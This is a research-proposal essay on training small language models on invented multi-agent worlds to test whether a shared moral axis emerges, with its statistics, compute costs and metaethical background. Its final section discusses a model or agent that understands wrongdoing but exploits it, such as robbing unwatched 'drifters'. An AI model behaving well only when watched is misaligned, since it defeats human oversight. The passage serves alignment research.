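| Invented worlds without stakes | 4 | To see what the method finds when nobody can help or harm anyone |
| One of the worlds with stakes, plus a made-up word for disapproval | 1 | To check that the method can find an axis that is almost certainly there |
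| Modern English, nineteenth-century Polish, Classical Chinese | 3 | To compare invented worlds with human writing |
| Modern English without moral language | 1 | To see whether the axis survives without moral words |
| Modern English without words for distance | 1 | To see how well a non-moral concept survives the same treatment |
| Modern English with as much text deleted at random | 1 | To measure the damage from having less text |

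Each invented world has its own terrain, food and grammar, with made-up words throughout. It also has four kinds of act that could harm another creature, such as emptying its food store, breaking its shelter, giving it a false warning, or eating food that a group gathered without having helped to gather it. For each kind, the designer writes pairs of an act and a harmless counterpart, such as taking a root from Bel's store and taking one from the ground.

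After all eight worlds are finished, a random draw decides which four have stakes. In those four, a creature with an empty store goes hungry. In the other four, stores refill at once, shelters mend themselves and false warnings do no harm, so no creature can affect how another fares. The same events can occur in both kinds of world, and creatures in either can have bad luck, for example when their roots rot.

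The creatures are rewarded only for food and survival, which may not be enough to produce anything like a norm. When Perolat and colleagues rewarded agents only for apples, the agents became territorial and did not punish greed. The worlds with stakes therefore need conditions in which a creature that witnesses a theft benefits from refusing to share with the thief, perhaps because a creature that has robbed one neighbour often robs the next. The laboratory can find suitable conditions in practice worlds separate from the eight.

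The experiment should then measure, in bits, how much a creature's past conduct improves predictions of whether witnesses share food with it. Worlds where conduct barely improves these predictions should stay in the main comparison, because if worlds were dropped after seeing how they turned out, the remaining ones would no longer be a random draw.

For one of the four kinds of act in each world, chosen at random, the corpus leaves out everything that witnesses later do to the offender. This lets the laboratory test whether the model groups that kind of act with the other three.

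Each world also has drifters, solitary creatures that cross the map once. They can lose food like any other creature, but they cannot return a favour or retaliate. The corpus leaves out witnesses' reactions to harm done to drifters, too. Drifters help distinguish a concept of harm from a concept of what damages cooperation, provided that creatures that rob drifters are no more likely than others to rob their neighbours. The laboratory can check this in the simulation's records.

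The filter for moral language removes mentions of verdicts, law and guilt from the English text but keeps descriptions of what victims and bystanders do next. The control concept is nearness, or whether two creatures or people are close together. Unlike humour, which is absent from the simulations, nearness occurs in every corpus. It also affects many kinds of event, and the laboratory can adjust the simulations until knowing who is near improves predictions about as much as knowing who has robbed whom.

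### Same design, different starting weights

All the models have the same architecture, a transformer with 125 million parameters and hidden states of 768 numbers. Each trains on 2.5 billion tokens, following the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The Classical Chinese corpus has only about half that much text, so its models train on it twice. The invented worlds can produce as much text as needed. If each action becomes a sentence of eight tokens, one world needs about 310 million actions, or 26,000 games with 12 creatures and 1,000 steps each.

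The laboratory trains three models on each corpus, 45 in all, and gives every model its own random starting weights, because two models that start from identical weights can resemble each other regardless of their training data. The laboratory should also save an untrained copy of each model as a baseline.

Fitting probes also involves randomness. An early analysis in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* did not control it, and the similarity between moral directions seemed to jump between about 0.28 and 0.38 during training. Fixing the random seed removed the jumps.

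### From audit to intervention

Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, their planned analyses and their interpretation of each possible outcome before any model processed their new pairs. The laboratory should do the same, because 15 corpora allow many comparisons, and researchers could pick a favorable one after seeing the results.

It then audits the corpora for leakage. The audit must confirm that the withheld reactions are missing from the invented worlds. It must also check that no single word reveals which act in a pair is harmful, as would happen if the same verb described every harmful act.

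The filtered English is much harder to audit. If readers check 3,000 random passages and find no moral language, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of all passages (3/3,000) contain any. Those passages could still total 2.5 million tokens.

After training, the laboratory runs new text from each world through that world's model and records the hidden state after each act. It keeps only the three kinds of act whose social consequences appeared in the training data, and sorts these acts by whether uninvolved witnesses later shared food with the creature responsible or refused to. It then computes the mean-difference direction between the two groups. For the human corpora, the laboratory can use short stories in which neighbours later help someone or refuse to sell him bread.

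The main score is how often the resulting direction ranks a harmful act of the fourth, withheld kind below its harmless counterpart. Guessing would give 50%. The score should stay close to 50% in worlds without stakes, because witnesses there have no reason to care what they saw.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar test on OLMo-2 1B, an ordinary language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The sentences in each pair described the same action, but a fairly mild word changed its moral character. For example, someone lied to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. The pairs followed four patterns, based on motive, target, consequence and role. A probe trained on three of the patterns correctly classified 85% of sentences in the fourth. A classifier that only counted words scored 60%, and a probe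 on an untrained version of the model scored 55%.

The laboratory should report both baselines. On simpler pairs, such as betraying versus greeting a woman, counting words alone scored 86%, so a high score on them would be little evidence about the model.

Equal scores can also hide differences between corpora. Reblitz-Richardson further trained copies of an early version of the same model, each on one of three texts: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or Darwin. Moral probes reached 74 or 75% in every case. But when random noise was added to the hidden states, the probes failed soonest in the model trained on repeated statements. This was partly because that model's hidden states contained smaller numbers, so the same noise disturbed them more. After a correction for this, the gap between the statements and the fables was only just distinguishable from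 chance. A laboratory that uses this test should scale the noise to the hidden states.

The laboratory next tests whether the axis is specifically moral. It adapts the control pairs to the invented worlds, for example finding a root or losing one to rot, meeting a healthy creature or a feverish one, and breaking another creature's shelter or one's own. It also fits a direction to luck alone and tests how well that direction sorts conduct. If the luck direction sorts conduct as well as the supposed moral axis does, the model probably has only an evaluative axis. In the human corpora, the comparisons can include manners, prudence and taste.

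Liga and colleagues found that several common shortcuts make a component look more specifically moral than it is: comparing raw effects instead of shares of the total, using controls with different surrounding wording, and testing components on the pairs used to select them. The laboratory should therefore choose the layer on one set of pairs and test it on another, with the same sentence patterns for moral and non-moral contrasts.

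To compare axes between worlds, the experimenter has to rotate one model's hidden states onto another's. The worlds share no words, but the experimenter knows the event behind every sentence and can express the same neutral events, such as walking and digging, in every grammar. These events serve as anchors for the rotation, and hidden states of 768 numbers require at least 767 independent anchors. The match between the models' directions for nearness shows how closely an ordinary concept aligns across worlds.

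Finally, the laboratory intervenes on the axis and, for comparison, on random directions. Removing the axis after the model reads about a theft should make it less likely to predict that witnesses will refuse to share, but should barely change its predictions about rotting roots.

### Hours and dollars

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

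Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 125 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens therefore takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training one with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰, or 64 times as many.

NVIDIA lists a server with eight B200 chips at 36 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in BF16, a number format common in training. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Without it, the server runs at half that speed, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. The preliminary figure for NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip is 4 × 10¹⁵. Training programs seldom use a chip's full speed, so the table assumes 40% of these per-chip figures. The price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026),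 which put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November.

| | 125 million parameters, 2.5 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Time on one B200 | 35 minutes | 37 hours |
| Time on one Rubin | 20 minutes | 21 hours |
| Rental cost on a B200 | $5.50 | $353 |

Training all 45 small models would take 26 hours on a single B200 and cost about $250. The laboratory could then train a billion-parameter model on each of 13 corpora, leaving out Polish and Classical Chinese because neither has enough text. This would take two and a half days on eight B200s and cost about $4,600.

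Real training runs suggest that these estimates are reasonable. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a set standard in early 2024 took 45 minutes on eight H100s, an older chip. By autumn 2025, enthusiasts had reduced this to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, or 19 minutes of one chip's time. Willison (2026) quotes a cost of about $73 for three hours of training on eight H100s, which produced a model that beats the original GPT-2.

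H100s may be the cheaper choice. They rented for $2.74 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and a B200 is only a little over twice as fast at this work. Either way, designing the worlds, training the creatures and checking the filters would probably cost far more than training the language models.

### Why more worlds are better than more runs

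The independent unit in this experiment is the corpus, because models trained on the same corpus differ only in their random starting points and share all of that corpus's peculiarities. Training hundreds of small models on the same few corpora would be cheap, but it would not make the main result much more certain.

The main analysis averages the three models for each world, which leaves eight scores. It then takes the difference between the average for worlds with stakes and the average for worlds without. To find out how often chance would produce a difference this large, the laboratory recalculates it for every way in which the draw could have split the eight worlds four and four:

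8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

If all four worlds with stakes score higher than all four without, only the actual split, out of 70 possible splits, gives so large a difference. The one-sided p-value is then 1/70, or 0.014, which is the smallest this test can give. Treating the 24 models as independent would greatly overstate the evidence, because there would be 2.7 million possible splits and the smallest p-value would be 0.0000004.

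| Worlds of each kind | Possible splits | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tested whether six moral concerns fall into the two groups of three that moral psychologists predict. Six units were too few, because they can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which made the smallest possible p-value 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The author acknowledges this, and also that nobody had checked whether the test could detect groups deliberately planted in the data. In this experiment, the world with a word for disapproval provides that kind of check.

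Four worlds of each kind leave little room for exceptions. In a test that uses only the order of the scores, if one world without stakes outscores only the lowest-scoring world with stakes, the p-value rises from 1/70 (0.014) to 2/70 (0.029). Two such reversals raise it to 4/70 (0.057). Running several main tests also requires a stricter threshold for each. The experiment can still meet the usual corrected threshold for three tests, 0.05/3 = 0.017, but cannot meet the threshold for four, 0.0125.

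The precision of the averages also depends mostly on the number of worlds. With k worlds of one kind and m models for each, the standard error of their average score is

√(σ²_world / k + σ²_run / (k × m))

where σ_world is the typical variation between worlds and σ_run the variation between models trained on the same world. Suppose these are 10 and 5 percentage points. Four worlds with one model each give a standard error of 5.6 points. Three models per world reduce it to 5.2, and no number of models can bring it below 5.0. Eight worlds with one model each give 4.0.

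A matched design would make this problem worse, though it sounds more careful than using eight unrelated worlds. If the laboratory built four worlds and made two versions of each, one with stakes and one without, a random draw could only swap the labels within each pair. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value would be 0.063.

The random draw does not make the worlds representative, so several designers should write them independently. If one person designed all eight, the worlds would share that person's habits, as neighbouring human traditions share customs.

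### What each hypothesis predicts

The experiment has to account for two explanations besides natural concepts and shared text. A moral axis could be only the moral part of a general sense of good and bad, or it could reflect the payoffs of cooperation, in which case a learner tracks whatever makes others stop cooperating.

| Result | Natural moral concept | Shared text | General evaluation | Cooperative payoffs |
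|---|---|---|---|---|
| An axis forms in worlds with stakes | Yes | No, or unrelated ones | Yes | Yes |
| A direction fitted to luck sorts conduct about as well | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harming a drifter ranks as worse than leaving it alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Axes match between worlds with different payoffs | Yes | No | Yes | Only where the payoffs are similar |
| The axis survives in English without moral language | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |

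None of these explanations predicts an axis in worlds without stakes. If one appeared there, the likely cause would be the grammar or the method, so a positive result in the other worlds would be suspect too.

An axis in the worlds with stakes would count against the shared-text explanation, but the other three explanations all predict it. The luck test separates general evaluation from the rest. Existing evidence suggests that many models would fail this test, since directions for moral and non-moral standards overlap heavily in ordinary models. The laboratory should therefore compare the models trained on each invented world with those trained on ordinary English. If the direction for luck sorts conduct equally well in both, the invented world may have produced roughly the same result as human text, even though neither model has a distinct moral axis.

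Harm to drifters is the clearest way to distinguish a natural moral concept from cooperative payoffs, since it causes a loss without endangering anyone's cooperation. A model that ignored this harm would still not rule out every natural concept of morality, because many human societies have had stricter rules about stealing from neighbours than about stealing from strangers.

The payoffs should also differ enough between worlds to make the fourth row informative. False warnings might ruin cooperation in a world where creatures depend on each other to spot predators, but hardly affect it in another. If the model trained on the second world's corpus still ranked false warnings as low as theft, harm to the victims would explain the ranking better than lost cooperation.

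### When the models are too small

If no axis appears in the invented worlds, the models may be too weak to form one. Studies of ordinary text give a rough idea of how large a model needs to be.

General evaluation appears even in small models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) extracted directions for positive and negative sentiment from GPT-2 small, which has about as many parameters as the small models in this experiment. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) found a moral direction in BERT, whose larger version has about 340 million parameters. Scores along that direction had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings. But the method used on BERT scores short phrases, and the comparison of models in five languages suggests that it works well only after extra training on how sentences relate.

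Distinctions that depend on context take more training. Reblitz-Richardson could detect morally loaded words in OLMo-2 1B after about 2 billion tokens. The model's ability to tell a protective lie from a humiliating one developed between about 4 and 19 billion tokens, then levelled off. A model trained on 2.5 billion tokens of English might recognise "betrayed" but be unable to judge conduct in context. About 20 billion tokens should be enough for that, which is the main reason to train the larger models as well.

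Models continue to improve well beyond that size. Xu and colleagues report that probes for different kinds of ethical question reached 80 to 90% accuracy in a 4-billion-parameter base model, compared with about 95% in models with 70 billion parameters or more. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human choices about whom a self-driving car should save. Increasing size tenfold reduced the average distance from human preferences by about 21%, and small models varied much more than large ones. The study measured the choices of mostly instruction-tuned models, so the trend may not apply to directions in base models.

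As small models grow, they can also improve steadily on one task and not at all on another. In the *Pythia* (2023) family, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 21% at 70 million parameters to 55% at a billion. Accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a sentence refers to, stayed between 51 and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. A model without this ability may confuse the victim with the thief when it reads about a theft.

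Invented worlds are much simpler than web text, so small models may do better on them. The laboratory can check by asking each model to predict who holds a root after several exchanges, or which creatures saw a theft. A missing axis is informative only if the model passes these tests and represents nearness, the axis appears in the world with a word for disapproval, and conduct helped to predict what witnesses did.

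A weak model could also get extra training on data that contains no human text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters that first learned to predict patterns generated by simple grid-based rules. They then learned from ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast. Similar preparation might help a model follow events in an invented world, though nobody appears to have tried it.

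### When the designers supply the answer

A positive result is misleading if the designers wrote morality into the worlds. For example, the simulation in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) would not work for this experiment. It was built to study how morality evolves in a prehistoric hunter-gatherer society, and the researchers gave the agents different moral dispositions from the start. The agents were also language models, which had already learned human morality from text.

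*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises both problems for a wider group of simulations. In one naming game, each agent was instructed to maximise its own points. In another experiment, groups of twelve agents decided how much to give one another over twelve rounds. According to the paper, it is unsurprising that such agents sometimes enforce norms in recognisably human ways, since they were trained on human data. The paper also notes that many laboratory experiments with people specify the payoffs, so specifying them does not by itself make an experiment worthless.

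Creatures with random starting weights have no human text to draw on, but the designers still choose the payoffs. To limit the designers' influence, the laboratory could pick each world's payoffs at random from a wide range that satisfies the conditions for a social dilemma. It could also recruit designers who do not know the purpose of the experiment, because someone who knows that a world is for a study of morality may well make thieves easy to recognise and kindness profitable.

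The laboratory would also repeat each simulation with stakes using creatures that have learned nothing and act at random. These creatures still empty one another's stores, and the victims still go hungry, but witnesses do not treat thieves differently. The laboratory would train new models on these records and test them on the same pairs of acts. Because random witnesses give no useful signal, the laboratory would have to fit the direction to the designers' labels of harmful and harmless acts in both the original and the new models. If both sets of models scored equally well, the direction would come from the rules about hunger and shelter that the designers wrote, rather than from how the creatures had learned to treat each other.

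## What convergence or divergence would show about morality

If models trained on invented worlds turned out to have a moral axis, some people would take this as evidence for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which don't depend on anyone's opinion of them. Whether they would be right depends on what kind of facts these are. If moral facts cause nothing, as some realists think, they cannot influence what a learner represents, and the experiment has no direct bearing on them. Naturalist realists think that moral facts are ordinary facts of the kind science studies, so a learner could discover them.

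### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) compares goodness to health. A healthy person usually sleeps well, heals quickly and has plenty of energy. Each of these supports the others, but a person can have some without the rest. Boyd thinks that human goods such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life also support one another, with help from social arrangements such as mutual respect and democracy. On his account, goodness is this cluster of goods and whatever holds it together, and an act is good to the extent that it promotes them.

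People can talk about the cluster without knowing its definition. Boyd holds that a word refers to a property if the property regulates how people use the word, so that what they say tends to become truer of it over time. Biologists before Darwin thought God had designed every species, yet they learned a great deal about anatomy. Similarly, people who think morality consists of divine commands can still judge fairly reliably what helps and harms human beings.

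If Boyd is right, models trained on different literatures should all learn something like this cluster, because the cluster affects what happens to people in every literature. But the cluster consists of human needs, and creatures with different needs would have a different one, so the theory supports only the modest reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defines a right act as one it would be rational to approve if everyone affected counted equally and all the facts were vividly known. He explains how such a standard could influence events by comparing it to a standard for roofs. A roof may collapse because its rafters should have been thicker for the local snow. Similarly, a society that ignores some people's interests risks unrest, and pressure from those people can push its norms towards counting their interests. Railton admits that this process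 is unreliable, since plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for centuries.

The process should work best where people have similar interests and almost anyone can harm anyone else. Railton therefore expects earlier and more stable agreement about aggression, theft and promises than about social hierarchy. The Moral Choice Machine results loosely fit this pattern. Killing and stealing scored near the bottom in every version, while the scores for marriage and churchgoing changed. But many other theories would predict the same results. Railton concedes that his historical evidence is too general to distinguish his account from close rivals, such as one that equates a person's good with pleasure.

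### Morality as knowledge about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser (2017) propose in *Evolution and Moral Realism* that moral facts are facts about what supports stable cooperation. On this view, true moral principles belong to sets of norms that would make cooperation beneficial and share the benefits fairly enough to give almost everyone a reason to keep cooperating.

Moral thinking can be compared to ancient astronomy. Early astronomers were wrong about what the stars were, but their beliefs helped people navigate and keep track of the seasons because those beliefs depended on how the sky moved. Beliefs about witches had no such connection to the world. Burning witches did not save the crops, and if persecution brought a community together, any other story about outsiders would have worked as well.

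The important question is whether moral beliefs would have been different if the conditions for cooperation had been different. Sterelny and Fraser think some would. They conjecture that our attitude to cruelty would be different if people could cooperate only where cruel punishment had wide support. Nobody can rerun human history to check, but an experimenter can compare the norms of simulated worlds with different payoffs.

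Sterelny and Fraser defend moral thinking only in part, because they think it has other functions too. Some norms merely coordinate behaviour or display loyalty to a group. Once a norm is established, members have reasons to conform even if the norm makes cooperation harder. This fits the groups of agents that settled on planting blue berries, though none of the agents preferred blue. Other groups planting red would not be evidence against a common moral structure. It would be more troubling for that idea if groups with the same opportunities and risks treated thieves in opposite ways.

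### Street's evolutionary argument

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution can explain moral agreement without appealing to moral truth. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, parents who cared for their children left more descendants. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral facts they believe in.

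If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were mostly true, as if a boat drifting on the wind and tides happened to reach Bermuda. If there is a relation, the moral realist has to claim that our ancestors did better because they could grasp moral truths. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Judging that they should care for their children led people to do so, and this helped the children survive whether or not the judgement was true. The same approach explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, a tendency many now reject as unjust.

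Street's argument applies directly to models trained on human text. She argues that selection would favour, for example, the judgements that we should help our family, return good treatment and shun people who do deliberate harm. Chinese and Polish writers inherited these tendencies from the same distant ancestors. A common axis in models trained on the two literatures could therefore come from human biology, even if neither culture had influenced the other.

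*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises an objection to Street's argument by asking whether natural selection produced human morality. Simulations remove this objection because reward takes the place of reproductive success, and the experimenter knows what the pressures were, having set them. Street also asks readers to imagine that humans had evolved more like lions, with males that often kill cubs fathered by others, or like social insects, which care little for their own survival. She expects that our values would then have been very different. A laboratory could build worlds with payoffs like these and see what norms develop. If each world produced norms that suited its payoffs, the payoffs would explain the norms without appeal to moral truth.

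However, Sterelny and Fraser would expect the same result. If moral facts are facts about cooperation, agents that adjust their norms to the conditions for cooperation are tracking moral facts, much as animals track predators. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) also defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

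Street replies to naturalists that they still have to show which natural facts are the moral ones. To do that, they must rely on their moral judgements, which evolution has influenced. An experiment cannot settle this part of the dispute. It can show that a learner's distinction depends on harm or on lost cooperation, but measuring hidden states cannot show that harm or lost cooperation is what makes an act wrong.

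In the proposed experiment, the creatures in the corpus learn to get food and survive, while the language model learns to predict what they do. The model's axis could therefore accurately represent the creatures' norms even if those norms had no moral merit, just as a historian can understand the divine right of kings without believing in it.

### Moral Twin Earth

Before anyone can say whether two learners agree about morality, they need to decide whether both have moral concepts. The Twin Earth thought experiment shows why this is difficult. On this imaginary planet, the lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O, and people there use "water" to mean XYZ. A visitor who uses the word to mean H₂O and insists that the lakes contain no water is not really contradicting them.

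In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue that Boyd's theory makes moral words work in much the same way. Their best-known objection, summarised in Levy's *Moore on Twin Earth*, involves a planet where a different property regulates how people use moral words. Suppose our use of "right" depends on people's welfare and theirs depends on duties that hold whatever the consequences. They think it is wrong to lie to save a life, and we think it is right. On Boyd's theory, as Horgan and Timmons interpret it, the two sides are talking about different things. Yet they seem to disagree about what to do, which suggests that the regulating property does not settle what moral words mean.

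Philosophers dispute how much the Moral Twin Earth argument proves. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many consider it fatal to any naturalist theory it applies to. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, rejects the kind of realism that Boyd defends but thinks that this argument fails to refute it. The argument also depends on a shared intuition that the people of Earth and Twin Earth disagree. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, points out that nobody had tested the argument's core assumption in nearly 30 years. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the intuitions against a critic who considers them unreliable.

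The same problem could arise in an invented world where witnesses refuse to share food with any creature that has fed a sick neighbour. A model trained on records of that world might put feeding the sick at the same end of an axis as theft. If the sickness spreads through shared food, the refusal protects the group, and most people would recognise its purpose. If the sickness is not contagious, the axis still has the role of a moral one, because it predicts whom bystanders will shun, but grouping feeding the sick with theft looks wrong.

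Role alone is too loose a test, because it would count a rule about which colour of berry to plant, or the avoidance of anyone with a fever, as moral. Requiring the content to match human morality is too strict, because it would make moral disagreement with another kind of creature impossible by definition. Horgan and Timmons call a theory "chauvinistic" if it ties a word so closely to one group's usage that it rules out real disagreements.

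Boyd's remarks on translation suggest a compromise. He thinks we identify the moral words of a foreign language by looking for the words people use to discuss human goods and harms. An axis in an invented world could likewise count as moral if it predicts how bystanders treat an agent and mostly reflects how that agent affects others' needs, whatever those needs are. People whose axes meet this test could still disagree about which needs matter most.

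The proposed experiment already uses both criteria, because it finds the axis from witnesses' reactions and tests it on a withheld kind of harm. If the axis consistently ranked those harmful acts as better than harmless ones, the laboratory should report a possible case of Moral Twin Earth instead of counting the result as a failure.

Some cases may have no right answer. Boyd compares them to populations partway between an old species and a new one, which biologists cannot assign to either without drawing an artificial line. An axis that covers theft and violence but not broken promises might be such a case.

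### How far a positive result should change someone's mind

Suppose someone thinks that naturalist realism and a view that explains norms by payoffs alone are equally likely. On the second view, creatures learn to shun whatever damages cooperation, and there are no moral facts for them to discover. Suppose also that the models have a 70% chance of converging on a moral axis if realism is true and a 60% chance if payoffs explain everything. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to put them close together because both views predict convergence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of realism after the models converge is

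0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 54%

The result has hardly changed the probability. Raising it above 95% would take 20 independent results of this strength, and simulations from one laboratory would not be independent.

A better test looks for something that only one of the views predicts. Robbing one of the proposed experiment's drifters, for example, harms it without damaging cooperation. Suppose that, once an axis has formed, the chance that it also ranks robbing a drifter as worse than leaving it alone is 50% under realism and 10% under the payoffs view:

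| Result | Probability under realism | Probability under payoffs alone | Probability of realism afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An axis forms | 0.7 | 0.6 | 54% |
| It then ranks robbing a drifter as worse | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85% |
| It then treats robbing a drifter as neutral | 0.5 | 0.9 | 39% |

This finding would be stronger evidence than ten more results like the first. But a general sense of good and bad would also produce it, so the axis would first have to pass the luck test.

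The 85% also depends on which kind of realism is under test. It suits a theory like Boyd's, adapted to the creatures' needs, because a hungry drifter has needs too. The drifter's interests also count in Railton's theory, but his explanation of how norms improve relies mostly on groups that can pressure others. He would not be surprised if the creatures ignored drifters, and he could say that the creatures' norms were mistaken.

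Sterelny and Fraser's theory predicts much the same as the payoffs view in every row, since both expect norms to follow the conditions for cooperation. A result that is equally probable under two views cannot favour either. The two views differ over whether facts about cooperation are moral facts, which is a philosophical question. Millum (2008) raises a related difficulty in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, arguing that a natural kind based on morality's biological function could play the explanatory role that naturalists give to moral facts.

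### What divergence would mean

If the models shared no axis, it could be because there is no common moral structure to find, because the models were too weak, or because their corpora lacked the necessary evidence.

Finding no axis is much less informative if the models may be too weak to form one. With the invented numbers above, the chance of finding no axis is 30% under realism and 40% under the payoffs view, so finding none would lower the probability of realism from 50% to 43%. If there is also an even chance that the models are too weak to form an axis under either view, the chances of finding none rise to 65% and 70%, and the probability of realism falls only to 48%.

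Missing evidence is a particular problem with human corpora. Boyd points out that moral traditions can start with different partial truths, draw on different social experiments and be distorted in different ways by powerful groups. His example is the divine right of kings, a doctrine that served rulers rather than human welfare. He says rulers would have found it useless if people hadn't already connected talk of rights with real needs. A corpus full of royal propaganda could therefore give a model strange views about kings but still contain enough about ordinary life for the model to learn a moral axis.

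The laboratory could distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Change to make | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The models are too weak | Train larger models for longer | The moral axes become more alike, and so do the directions for control concepts |
| The corpora lack evidence | Add records of the missing kinds of conduct | The moral axes become more alike |
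| There is no common structure | Make both changes | The moral axes still differ, although the control concepts match |

The comparison should begin with worlds that have the same payoffs but different terrain and grammar. If the payoffs differ, Sterelny and Fraser would expect some differences in the norms, so divergence would not count against their view.

An axis could also split in two. Boyd's cluster exists only because human goods support one another, and they may not do so in other worlds. If helping a neighbour has no connection with keeping a promise in such a world, a model might represent each well but along separate directions. That would suggest that morality is a single subject for humans because of how they live.

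Lasting divergence would be strong evidence against the strong reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that many kinds of mind would form the same concept. It would be weaker evidence against moral realism, because realists accept that everyone could be wrong about morality and so can accept that every model tested is wrong too. Divergence would mainly deprive them of an argument from independent discovery. Even that loss may not matter to realists who think moral facts have no causal powers. *Tracking the Moral Truth*, for example, argues that individuals could have evolved the ability to track such facts even though natural selection did not track them.

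### Recognising wrongdoing and caring about it

A model that represents the difference between right and wrong may be indifferent to it. Railton illustrates this with the sensible knave, a character from the philosopher David Hume. In Railton's version, the knave understands justice perfectly well and can agree that his attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" He can also tell honest people from those who only seem honest, which helps him decide whom to cheat.

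Some philosophers think moral judgements always motivate to some degree, so they would say that a person who calls an act wrong but has no motivation to avoid it isn't making a real moral judgement. Railton instead distinguishes between valuing something and measuring it by a standard. A person can judge a dog by the standards of a dog show without caring which dog wins. A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain the information needed to apply a moral standard, but not that the model values what meets the standard.

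People who understand what is good are usually also motivated to pursue it. Boyd suggests that sympathy explains this. People work out how others are faring partly by imagining themselves in the others' place, which also tends to make them care. Someone without sympathy would therefore usually be worse at judging others' welfare and less concerned about it. But Boyd thinks a nonhuman system could instead rely on a theory of human psychology, as some con artists may do, and so understand goodness without having any reason to pursue it. Sterelny and Fraser agree that moral facts do not motivate by themselves. They think the motivation comes from deep and fairly inflexible features of human personality.

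A language model trained only to predict text may still need features that represent moral concepts. To predict a novel about a betrayal, it has to represent what makes the act wrong, because this explains the victim's anger. It also has to predict the traitor's next lie, and training rewards it equally for predicting the anger and the lie. If removing the moral features made its predictions worse, this would show that the model uses them to predict text, but not that it prefers loyalty to betrayal.

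Agents that choose their own actions allow a more direct test. A researcher could give one the chance to rob a drifter when robbery would be profitable and nobody could witness or punish it. If the agent usually refrained, but robbed the drifter after the researcher removed the axis from its hidden states, the axis would be affecting its choices as well as its predictions.

One could object that the agent was only following a habit it had learned where thieves get punished, but Sterelny and Fraser's account of human morality makes this objection less persuasive. They think people are moral because it was usually in their interest, but that evolution made the commitment largely automatic, so it persists even when breaking a norm would benefit them. They regard people with this commitment as genuinely moral. To find out whether an agent's restraint is similar, the researcher could let it discover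 that robbing drifters is always safe and see how long the restraint lasts. An agent that soon began to rob drifters but still left its neighbours alone would be using the distinction much as the knave does.
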